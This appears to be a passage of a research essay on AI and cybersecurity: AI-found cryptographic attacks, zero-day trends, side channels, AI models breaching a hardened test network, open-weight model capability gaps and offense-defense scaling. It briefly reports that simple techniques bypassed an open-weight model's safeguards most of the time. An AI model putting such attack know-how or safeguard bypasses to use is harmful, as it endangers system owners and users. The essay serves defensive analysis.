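AI systems have made more original discoveries in cryptography. Most widely used ciphers and signature schemes rely on a mathematical assumption, for example that a certain problem can't be solved in a practical amount of time. Side-channel attacks don't disprove that assumption, but if it is false, every correct implementation is vulnerable, even one that is formally verified and leaks nothing.

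Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating as protection against attacks by quantum computers. The model took about 60 hours to develop this attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other speeds up an existing line of attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Neither attack affects systems in use.

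The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was much easier to verify than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed that nobody can check this way. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

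On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal Claude model and proofs checked in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on certain problems about these grids being hard even for quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers use to shorten keys. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem.

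The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US lattice-based standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to move to those standards.

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI reported more serious findings in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing unreleased models when, independently of the other, it discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice papers. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years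 earlier than planned.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, and they are restricting access to cryptographic research, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't check the findings themselves, but The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the US.

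The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, this would resemble 2017, when several teams with similar knowledge found Meltdown within months of each other. The companies warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", so they evidently expect others to find such weaknesses before long.

### Has AI found a new class?

| Discovery | Found by | Kind |
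|---|---|---|
| FP-DSS | TREVEX | Variant of attacks from 2019 that read old data from a processor's internal buffers |
| New trigger for FPVI | TREVEX | Variant |
| FPVI on Zhaoxin chips, Meltdown, Downfall | TREVEX | Rediscovery |
| Attacks on seven Rowhammer defences | AI agents | Variants |
| Weaknesses in Sigries | People | Variants |
| 39 measurements on iOS | AI agents | Variants |
| Processor features relevant to Spectre | AI agents | Rediscovery, except for features nobody had measured on a particular chip |
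| Working copies of Spectre and Prime+Probe | AI agents | Rediscovery |
| Faster attack on seven-round AES | AI model | Variant |
| Attack on HAWK | AI model | New class, narrowly |
| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | AI model | New class, narrowly |
| Unpublished weaknesses in internet cryptography | AI models | Probably a new class |

The attacks on HAWK and structured lattices count as new classes because each undermines an assumption that nobody had shown to be false. But cryptographers had already stated those assumptions and were trying to break them. NIST evaluates schemes like HAWK partly to invite attacks on them. Doubts about structured lattices go back at least to 2014, when researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described a quantum attack on Soliloquy, one of their own designs. The unpublished weaknesses are harder to classify, but cryptographers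 have been attacking the main algorithms behind internet security for decades.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI-found attack on hardware or software that violates an assumption nobody had questioned, as Spectre did. This may be partly because such an assumption is hard to set as a target. A researcher can ask a model to forge a HAWK signature and check the answer, but can't ask it to violate an assumption the researcher hasn't noticed. The Bell engineers weren't looking for a leak when they saw the spikes on their oscilloscope. A researcher could similarly have a model look for anything strange, but someone would still have to decide what to measure.

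The lack of an example is only weak evidence that AI systems can't find new attack classes. Timing attacks, Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown make four major classes in about 30 years of public research. Agents have been able to run long experiments for perhaps two years, and even at the whole field's rate, they would be expected to find only about a quarter of a class in that time. Most of the published studies also gave them known kinds of attack to work on. And an AI company that found a new hardware class might keep it private for a while, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

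## What capable attackers use in practice

In the attacks that defenders catch, even the most capable attackers usually don't rely on violating assumptions that nobody has questioned. The best evidence comes from zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Spies, spyware companies and some criminal groups use them, and most are ordinary software mistakes.

### What zero-days look like

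In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) examined 58 zero-days for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Of these, 39 corrupted memory, mostly through well-known kinds of error. The most common was use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after freeing it.

Only two of the 58 stood out as novel, and both were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that the research group Citizen Lab traced to the spyware company NSO Group. The first began with a routine arithmetic overflow in the code that decodes an old image format. The format has no scripting language, so the attackers built a small computer out of more than 70,000 of its logical operations and ran the next stage of the attack on it. The second escaped from the iPhone's sandbox using only errors in program logic. Both were remarkable engineering, but neither started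 a new attack class. Safe memory handling would have stopped the first, and the second relied on a kind of mistake programmers have always made.

Some attackers didn't need to find the bug themselves. By the end of 2021, Google knew of three zero-days that attackers had used against Android's kernel, and Linux developers had already known about all three. They discussed one in 2016 and wrote a patch, but nobody merged it until 2021, after the attack was discovered.

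Google's latest annual review is by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. They counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The mix of targets had changed a good deal since Stone's review:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days counted | 58 | 90 |
| Share that corrupted memory | 67% | about 35% |
| Share in browsers | 43% | under 10% |
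| Number in phones | 12 | 15 |

The comparison is rough because different teams at Google compiled the lists, and counts change as old attacks are discovered. Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, already gave a count of 69 for 2021.

Charrier and colleagues described the year's flaws as "known, yet prolific, problems", though they did not grade each one for novelty. Many were in business software and network equipment. Some were mistakes that a memory-safe language does not prevent. Some products allowed command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's input to the operating system, which runs it as a command. Others failed to check whether a user had logged in.

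Well-funded attackers used such flaws too. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 and linked 18 of those to commercial surveillance companies. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten to espionage groups linked to China, which concentrated on security and networking devices. The researchers also described a campaign in which such groups may have stolen source code and development documents from technology companies. That material could help attackers find more flaws in the same products, so the campaign looks like an investment in familiar methods.

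These lists contain only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Stone asked whether the bugs look familiar because defenders know how to detect familiar bugs. Since 2014, Google had recorded only two zero-days in messaging apps, although spies want to read messages. Researchers had a public copy of the exploit for just five of the 58 flaws, so they could seldom tell whether an attacker had used an ordinary bug in an unusual way. The figures are good evidence that familiar flaws are enough for many serious attackers, but much weaker evidence about the most careful ones.

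### Spectre and Rowhammer outside the laboratory

In April 2022, Stone knew of no zero-day attack that had exploited a processor vulnerability. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues described no Spectre or Rowhammer attack, and no confirmed malicious use of either appears to have become public since. The closest to an exception is a working Spectre exploit that the researcher Julien Voisin found in 2021 on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. It could read the Linux file that holds password hashes. The exploit apparently came from a commercial toolkit for testing security, so its discovery does not show that anyone had used it against a victim.

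In a 2022 online debate about AI risk, a career hardware and software engineer argued that people who cite side channels to show that secure software is hopeless ignore the details that make these attacks impractical. Researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer dozens of times in eight years, yet nobody knew of a real attack. The engineer attributed this to the attacker practically needing the target's help, because the target has to run the attacker's code, and argued that if the operator refuses, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.

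Most recent attacks, including GoFetch, TONTOU, Branch Target Reuse, Phoenix and GPUBreach, require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. Some timing attacks need only a network connection. Brumley and Boneh stole an RSA key this way, and Hertzbleed attacked SIKE remotely too.

Researchers have also carried out Spectre and Rowhammer attacks over a network, under less practical conditions. In 2018, a Graz team's NetSpectre attack leaked 15 bits per hour in its basic form. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 17 hours, even if the attacker already knows where the key is in memory. Throwhammer, from the same year, flipped bits by sending network traffic to servers whose network cards let other machines access their memory directly. Few computers outside data centres have such cards.

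Low speed matters less when the attacker can run code locally. The kernel attacks of 2026 read only five to eight bytes per second, but password hashes and encryption keys are short enough to read at that rate.

The engineer's advice also doesn't suit every system. It makes sense for a flight computer or a company's internal database. But a cloud provider sells strangers the right to run code on its machines, a browser runs code from nearly every page its user visits, and phones run apps from thousands of developers. The normal security model for these systems includes attackers who can run code.

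Nobody has confirmed an attack, perhaps partly because some have gone unnoticed. A Spectre attack reads data without changing a file or crashing a program, so it may leave no evidence. Rowhammer changes memory, but an administrator might blame a faulty chip. Protections are also part of the reason, since browser makers and cloud companies deployed them against Spectre soon after its disclosure.

The most likely reason for the lack of attacks is that attackers have easier options. An attacker who steals the root password's hash with TONTOU still has to crack it. A typical kernel bug gives full control directly, and OpenAI's pipeline showed how cheap such bugs have become to find. An attacker with a budget would buy the kernel bug. But if cost explains the lack of attacks, we can infer little from it about what attackers would do once the cheaper bugs ran out.

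### When easy routes close

Google has eliminated much of one bug class from Android. It reports that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. This worked because new code tends to contain the most bugs, and old code gets safer as people find and fix its bugs.

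In November 2025, Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is imprecise because it comes from a single flaw, which Google fixed before release, in about five million lines. Even if the true Rust rate were ten times higher, the C and C++ rate would still be about 500 times as high.

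Attackers still target phones. Charrier and colleagues counted 17 mobile zero-days in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. They attribute part of the latest rise to attackers chaining three or more flaws to do what once took fewer, and part to researchers recovering more complete chains. A higher count can therefore mean that each attack has become harder.

Attackers also went around the strongest defences. The 2025 browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed used components of the operating system or device, such as the software libraries for Qualcomm and Arm graphics chips. The flaws in those two libraries were ordinary memory errors. None of the escapes relied on a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox.

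In another case, attackers hid an exploit in image files for Samsung phones. A Samsung service that scanned new pictures used an image library that lacked several standard protections and ran it outside any sandbox, so one memory error was enough to give attackers access to all the user's photos and videos. Protections also mattered on Windows, where 75% of zero-days in 2019 targeted a component called Win32k. Microsoft hardened it in newer versions, and by 2021 its share had fallen to 20%.

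In these cases, attackers who lost one route moved to the next weakest piece of software, and plenty of weak software remained. Charrier and colleagues caution that the fall in browser attacks may partly reflect attackers getting better at hiding them.

Game consoles come closer to a case where attackers ran out of easy software attacks. Microsoft designed the Xbox 360 to run only software it had signed, even if the console's owner was the attacker. Hackers found a flaw in its hypervisor, which Microsoft fixed in 2007. In 2011, other hackers published a fault attack that slowed the processor and sent a very short electrical pulse to its reset line just as the start-up code was comparing two hashes. The processor then sometimes treated different hashes as equal and accepted modified software.

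This was a variant of the electrical glitches that pay-TV pirates had used against smartcards in the 1990s. But it shows that attackers will go outside the security model when that becomes the easiest way in. Unlike a remote attacker, the hackers owned the console and could retry for as long as they liked.

### Governments with unpublished techniques

Intelligence agencies sometimes have methods that the public doesn't know about. According to the former MI5 officer Peter Wright, British intelligence listened to a cipher machine in Egypt's London embassy in 1956 and worked out its settings from the clicks. The agency was using an acoustic side channel 40 years before Kocher's paper on timing attacks, and Wright described it publicly only in 1987.

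Flame, an espionage program discovered in the Middle East in 2012, is the best-documented modern example. It spread through local networks by posing as a Windows update, which required a signature that Windows would accept as Microsoft's. A digital signature covers a document's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so a signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same hash.

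Flame's makers exploited MD5, an old hash function. They began with two different certificates, P and P′, and calculated extra data S and S′ so that

MD5(P ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ S′)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. A Microsoft licensing service automatically signed the harmless certificate. The attackers copied its signature onto the other one, which let them sign software as Microsoft.

Cryptographers had known since 2004 that MD5 collisions were possible, and in 2008 a team that included Marc Stevens used one kind, a chosen-prefix collision, to forge a certificate that browsers would trust. The Flame malware's forged certificate relied on a variant of this method, so Microsoft could have prevented the forgery by retiring MD5 in time. But when Stevens analysed the certificate, he found that Flame's makers had used a collision attack that differed from all the published ones. They had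 done original mathematical research, and outsiders learned of it only because someone caught the malware.

According to Microsoft's analysis, certificates from the licensing service could already sign code on Windows XP, so an attacker didn't need a collision there. Windows Vista and later versions rejected those certificates because of an extra field in them, so the attackers needed the new collision technique only for those versions.

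Operation Triangulation, which Kaspersky found on its own employees' iPhones and disclosed in 2023, comes closer to a new class of hardware attack. The attackers used four zero-days. Apple's chips have a protection that stops even a compromised kernel from altering page tables, and the attackers bypassed it by writing to hardware registers that Apple's software did not use and no public document described. Kaspersky's researchers could not tell how the attackers learned of these registers, and they did not name a culprit.

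The failed assumption was that memory could be changed only in the documented ways. Undocumented processor features had surprised engineers before, so this too is probably a variant of a known problem, but hardly anyone outside Apple could have known to check those registers. The case resembles the channel Lyons found in seL4, where the hardware model also omitted a part of the processor that the kernel never used.

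### An AI attacker on a hardened network

Evaluators can also test what capability adds by giving a weaker and a stronger AI attacker the same target. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models, ran such a test and described it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure.

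OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute had reported the first complete success on an easier, weakly defended network only in April. Claude Mythos Preview solved that network in 3 of 10 attempts.

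According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute said that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired tools when existing ones were not enough. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests. Thesis9's detailed account mentions no new attack class.

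The institute also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out "novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A novel strategy can be a new combination of familiar kinds of flaw, so the rating doesn't imply that either model found a new class of attack like Spectre. If neither did, the test shows that a more capable attacker can use known classes of attack to defeat a defence that stopped a weaker attacker.

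Several conditions made the attack easier for the models. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

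Tests on real products suggest a less complete advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Attackers have begun to use AI to develop exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw.

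## Whether defenders must match the attacker's capability

The AI Security Institute's test network kept out a weaker AI attacker but not two stronger ones. If all security worked like this, defenders would be safe only while no attacker was much more capable than they were. The main argument that it does work like this begins with the limits of security proofs:

1. A security guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true.
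2. Some assumptions behind today's systems are false in ways that no defender knows about.
3. A more capable attacker finds these false assumptions first.
4. Defenders can't close a gap they don't know about.

Therefore security depends on parity.

### Testing the premises

Guarantees depend on their assumptions, but one false assumption need not undo every guarantee. seL4 has separate proofs of confidentiality and integrity, so one guarantee can fail while the other holds. Designers can also choose assumptions that are harder to break. Device-independent quantum cryptography, for example, needs no assumption about how a detector works.

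Nobody can directly show that unknown false assumptions exist, so the evidence for them is historical. Chip designers believed for more than 20 years that discarded instructions leave nothing useful behind, and that was probably not the last mistake of its kind. But a false assumption helps only attackers who can exploit it. RowPress, for example, is useless against a machine if the attacker can't influence its memory accesses. A cloud server that runs strangers' code on a processor with secret predictors very probably has an exploitable gap that nobody has found, while a heating controller that runs one fixed program might not have one.

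The claim that a more capable attacker will find a flaw first is stronger for mathematics than for hardware. An AI model can attack a signature scheme by reasoning and calculation alone, as Claude did with HAWK, but researchers had to measure real chips to find RowPress. Manufacturers have the circuit designs and can test a chip before anyone else owns one, so an outsider needs to be considerably more capable to find a flaw before they do. But manufacturers also had these advantages before 2018 and still missed Spectre.

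The argument that defenders must match the attacker's capability is weakest where it assumes they can't close a gap they don't know about. The Graz team's KAISER patch, meant for earlier timing attacks, also stopped Meltdown, which the team had not yet found. ProSpeCT's security proof covers kinds of prediction that no commercial chip used at the time. Both defences remove something that many different attacks need. But KAISER does not protect against Rowhammer, and its designers had to guess correctly that sharing an address space with the kernel was dangerous.

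Even matching the attacker's capability might not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, where a defender with a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Conversely, a defender far less capable than the attacker could still be safe if they had a correct security proof that rested on no false assumptions. Which case cybersecurity resembles depends on what happens as both sides improve.

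### When both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled how the balance shifts in several kinds of conflict when both sides invest more. Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless, because the attacker can go around it. A complete wall is much more than twice as good, so doubling the resources on both sides can favour the defender.

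Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough effort to find D. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses becomes a zero-day. On average, the attacker ends up with

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender missed. For a system with ten flaws, this gives:

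| Defender's effort (D) | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender put the same small effort into finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so increasing both efforts equally gives the attacker more zero-days. As both efforts keep growing, the defender finds most of the flaws, and the attacker is left with fewer zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

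The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the formula. It shows that parity is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety in this model. A defender who matches the attacker at an effort of 5 still faces 2.5 zero-days, but one who reaches the capability threshold of finding all ten flaws is safe from an attacker of any strength.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that effort finds flaws at a constant rate until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns. Correlated discoveries help the defender, because the attacker then tends to find flaws that the defender has already patched. This could matter if both sides use similar AI tools. In the long run, defenders win decisively only if they can find a large majority of their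 flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

It is unclear how far along this curve real software is. In 2005, Eric Rescorla argued that attackers had rarely found the same flaws as defenders, so finding and patching them did little good. That is what the model predicts when effort is low. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Spring (2023) explains in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that finding and removing flaws makes sense if few remain, but if the supply is large and will stay large, the money is better spent on fast patching and systems that can withstand a break-in.

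AI is quickly moving software along the curve, as OpenAI's 948 patched Linux flaws suggest. The essay *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* describes this as a change from sparse to dense sampling of a program's flaws. It predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

### Whether attack classes run out

A program of fixed length can contain only finitely many mistakes, but attack classes are harder to count. Each one corresponds to a false assumption, and any model of a computer leaves out an open-ended amount of physics. In 2010, for example, nobody had listed holding a DRAM row open too long as something to check. New chips also introduce behaviour that no one has examined.

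If the supply of attack classes never ran out, security would resemble missile defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe use as a contrasting case. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

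Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

When both sides double their missiles, the ratio of defending to attacking missiles (D/A) stays the same, but the number of hits doubles. The defender never covers every path, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

The supply of new attack classes seems unlikely to be endless, though, if the machine and the kind of attacker are fixed. Someone who can only send messages over a network has limited ways to disturb the machine and can observe only its replies and their timing. An attacker who can hold the machine, heat it and probe its circuits has many more options, but most defenders don't need to stop that attacker.

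If the number of classes is finite, the general pattern could still hold, but two of its other conditions are in doubt. The first is that a flaw known to both sides is harmless because the defender patches it. This condition comes from software, and it can fail for hardware, where a defender can know about Rowhammer for ten years and still own vulnerable memory. The second is that the defender can find nearly every flaw. An AI system can read every line of a program, but there is no equivalent list of places to look for false assumptions, so a defender who had found three attack classes couldn't tell how many remained.

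### How delays add up

Finding a new class is only part of a defender's job. The following illustration is the author's own, with invented numbers. It estimates how many attack classes an attacker can use at any one time:

classes in private use = discovery rate × (time until defenders learn + time to deploy a fix)

"Private use" here includes the time between when defenders learn of an attack class and when they replace the vulnerable machines. The formula is an example of Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop contains five customers on average.

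Suppose an attacker discovers one class every two years, defenders take a year to learn of it, and replacing the hardware takes another year. The first row of the table shows this case, and each later row adds one change:

| | Discoveries per year | Years until defenders learn | Years to deploy a fix | Average classes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker becomes ten times faster | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
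| Defenders also learn ten times faster | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Defenders also deploy ten times faster | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Defenders who match the attacker's improvement in research undo only half of the attacker's gain. Even if they learned of every new attack class instantly, the attacker would still have five in use, because replacing hardware takes a year. To undo the whole gain, defenders would also have to make and install chips ten times faster, which better researchers can't easily bring about.

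Defenders are not very safe even when the attacker has an average of one usable attack class. If discoveries come at random, the attacker has no usable class about 37% of the time at that average, and only 0.4% of the time when the average is 5.5.

Several assumptions make these figures pessimistic: the attacker finds every class before anyone else, every class works against the system in question, and the supply of new classes never runs out. The starting rate is also high. At the pace of public research, about four major classes in 30 years, the average would be about 0.27. The assumption that every fix works the first time is optimistic, judging by the history of Spectre defences.

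The result changes if the pool of exploitable classes is finite. Suppose a fixed design has 20. The slower attacker would take 40 years to find them all and the faster one four years. Each class stays usable for two years in either case, so the total exposure is 20 × 2 = 40 class-years for both attackers. With the faster attacker, the exposure is concentrated in about six years, so it is much worse during that period, but afterward nothing is left to exploit. In practice, owners would retire the machines long before the slower attacker had finished, so a slower attacker is still better for them.

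New chip designs also introduce new exploitable classes. If they introduce one every four years, attackers can't find more than 0.25 a year in the long run, however capable they are. If each class then stays open for two years after it is found, the average number open at once can't exceed 0.5. Once attackers are good enough to find each class soon after it appears, becoming more capable helps them little. The number of open classes then depends mainly on how often manufacturers introduce new ones and how long each stays open. Manufacturers might introduce them less often if they adopted leakage contracts before designing their chips.

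### What a superintelligent attacker could do

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks it is nearly impossible for lesser minds to build any fairly complicated system that would withstand a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He argues that attacks can cross layers of abstraction in ways that look meaningless within any one layer. For example, malware on a computer with no network connection can leak data by varying the speed of the hard drive, which a nearby microphone picks up. Neither the odd disk activity nor the microphone would reveal the leak on its own.

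This example supports the claim that designers overlook things. It gives less support to the claim that a superintelligence would always get in, because the attacker has already put malware on the computer and a microphone beside it. Critics have also pointed out that the public record is biased, since researchers get attention and money for attacks that work and nobody writes news stories about systems that held. No superintelligence has ever attacked anything, so the record can't settle the question either way. Ruthenis's position is about complicated systems and is extrapolated from the mistakes of human designers. A system simple enough to check completely may be an exception.

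Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has worked on provable safety with the physicist Max Tegmark, thinks defenders can reach a point where a more capable attacker has no advantage by extending formal models down to physics. For Rowhammer, he suggests modelling the electromagnetic and material behaviour of the memory chip. Engineers could use this model to identify every dangerous pattern of memory accesses, then translate programs into equivalent ones that never produce those patterns. No attacker can break the laws of physics, so a guarantee that depended only on those laws would hold even against a superintelligence.

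A model like this might have predicted RowPress and ColumnDisturb. But no two chips are identical, and some cells are much weaker than others. A proof would need a limit on how bad a manufactured cell can be, which can only be found by measurement. Memory makers would also have to reveal designs they now keep secret. Omohundro admits that the work is hard and that there may be little time for it. Under his plan, defenders would still rely on some assumptions, though fewer and better ones.

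In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), Bruce Schneier predicted that AI would discover entirely new types of vulnerability, which attackers would exploit and defenders would patch. He expected defenders to gain more overall, because attackers already used computers for speed and scale, while defence relied on people, who are slow and get bored. This is a good argument about detecting and responding to familiar attacks, but it is less convincing for a new attack class, because a fast automated defence still has to recognise that something is wrong.

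His newer essay, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), is more conditional. If AI gets good at writing and repairing code, he expects defenders to gain the advantage in newly written software. He doesn't expect the same for older devices, since many have no security team and some can't be updated. He also expects AI to remove the obvious flaws first, which makes the remaining ones subtler and more valuable. Attackers would then hoard those flaws and use them sparingly, as intelligence agencies do today, and a new class of hardware flaw would be ideal for this purpose.

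### The size of the current gap

The parity argument concerns attackers who are more capable than defenders. For now, many attackers are less capable, because companies own the strongest models and can restrict who uses them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, give a rough idea of what attackers without access to the restricted models can use.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on their cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had reached 171 by October, but caution that some scores come from only a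 few tests.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute estimated that the gap between open-weight and frontier models was four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that test particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations.

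Defenders can do a lot with a few months of early access. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software after Anthropic gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to everyone. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restricted release worked, but the timing roughly agrees with Epoch's estimate.

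Finding a flaw early helps only if the repair reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacker didn't need to be better than the defenders at finding flaws, because the fixes showed where the flaws were.

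A lead of six or seven months is long enough to patch most software but too short to replace a generation of processors or memory chips. Replacing them took a year even in the illustration above. The estimate also concerns tests built from known kinds of attack, so it gives little indication of who will find the next new class of attack like Spectre. The lead offers no protection against a government or company with its own leading model.

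APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) advises defenders to assume "parity on capability" with attackers rather than count on a lead. Its author reproduced Mythos's discovery of a bug in an operating-system kernel using weaker models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, by organising their work carefully. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, because reproducing a known discovery is easier than making a new one. The advice is still sensible, because wrongly assuming a lead would do a defender much more harm than wrongly assuming parity.

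### Removing what attackers need

Defenders can rely less on matching the attacker's capability, even without knowing which assumption will fail next. The most effective measure against the attacks described so far is to run no untrusted code. This would have stopped most of the recent ones before anyone knew about them, and it would stop future attacks that need a program on the victim's machine. It works only if attackers can't use an ordinary bug to run their own code, which is one reason to eliminate whole classes of bugs, even though doing so doesn't fix hardware flaws. Browsers and public clouds can't adopt this measure because they have to run untrusted code.

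Defenders can keep their most important secrets on separate computers, since programs on different computers share no cache, branch predictor or memory chip. A company could keep a signing key on a machine that only signs approved messages. An attacker could still time the machine's replies, as in Hertzbleed, so it should send every reply after the same fixed delay, long enough for the slowest calculation. This would hide timing differences even if nobody has discovered their cause. It would not hide radio emissions or power use from someone in the same building.

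Simpler hardware requires fewer security assumptions. A processor that never runs instructions ahead of time can't leak through transient execution, and a small processor can be verified with current proof methods. The hardware has to be simple enough to rule out other attacks too, since the attack on AES on a Raspberry Pi 2 needed only a cache and an unusual memory mapping. Simpler processors are also slower, which hardly matters for a device that signs a few messages a minute, but data centres usually choose chips for their speed.

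### Independent layers

A defender can also accept that individual defences will fail and use several of them. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how this works against AI attackers that each try something different. (He had reviewed the wider debate a year earlier in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).) Suppose a system has n layers, an attack gets past each one with probability p, and there are N independent attacks. The chance that at least one attack gets past every layer is

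L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When this chance is small, it is approximately N × pⁿ. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attacks, but each extra layer multiplies it by p, so relatively few extra layers can offset a large increase in attacks. In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten layers keep the risk from five attacks at about one in 1,000. By the same formula, 25 layers keep the risk from a million attacks below that level.

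Layers can also buy time for defenders to notice an intruder. If the attacker needs an average time τ to get past a layer, and defenders detect intruders at a rate λ, an attack gets through n layers unnoticed with probability

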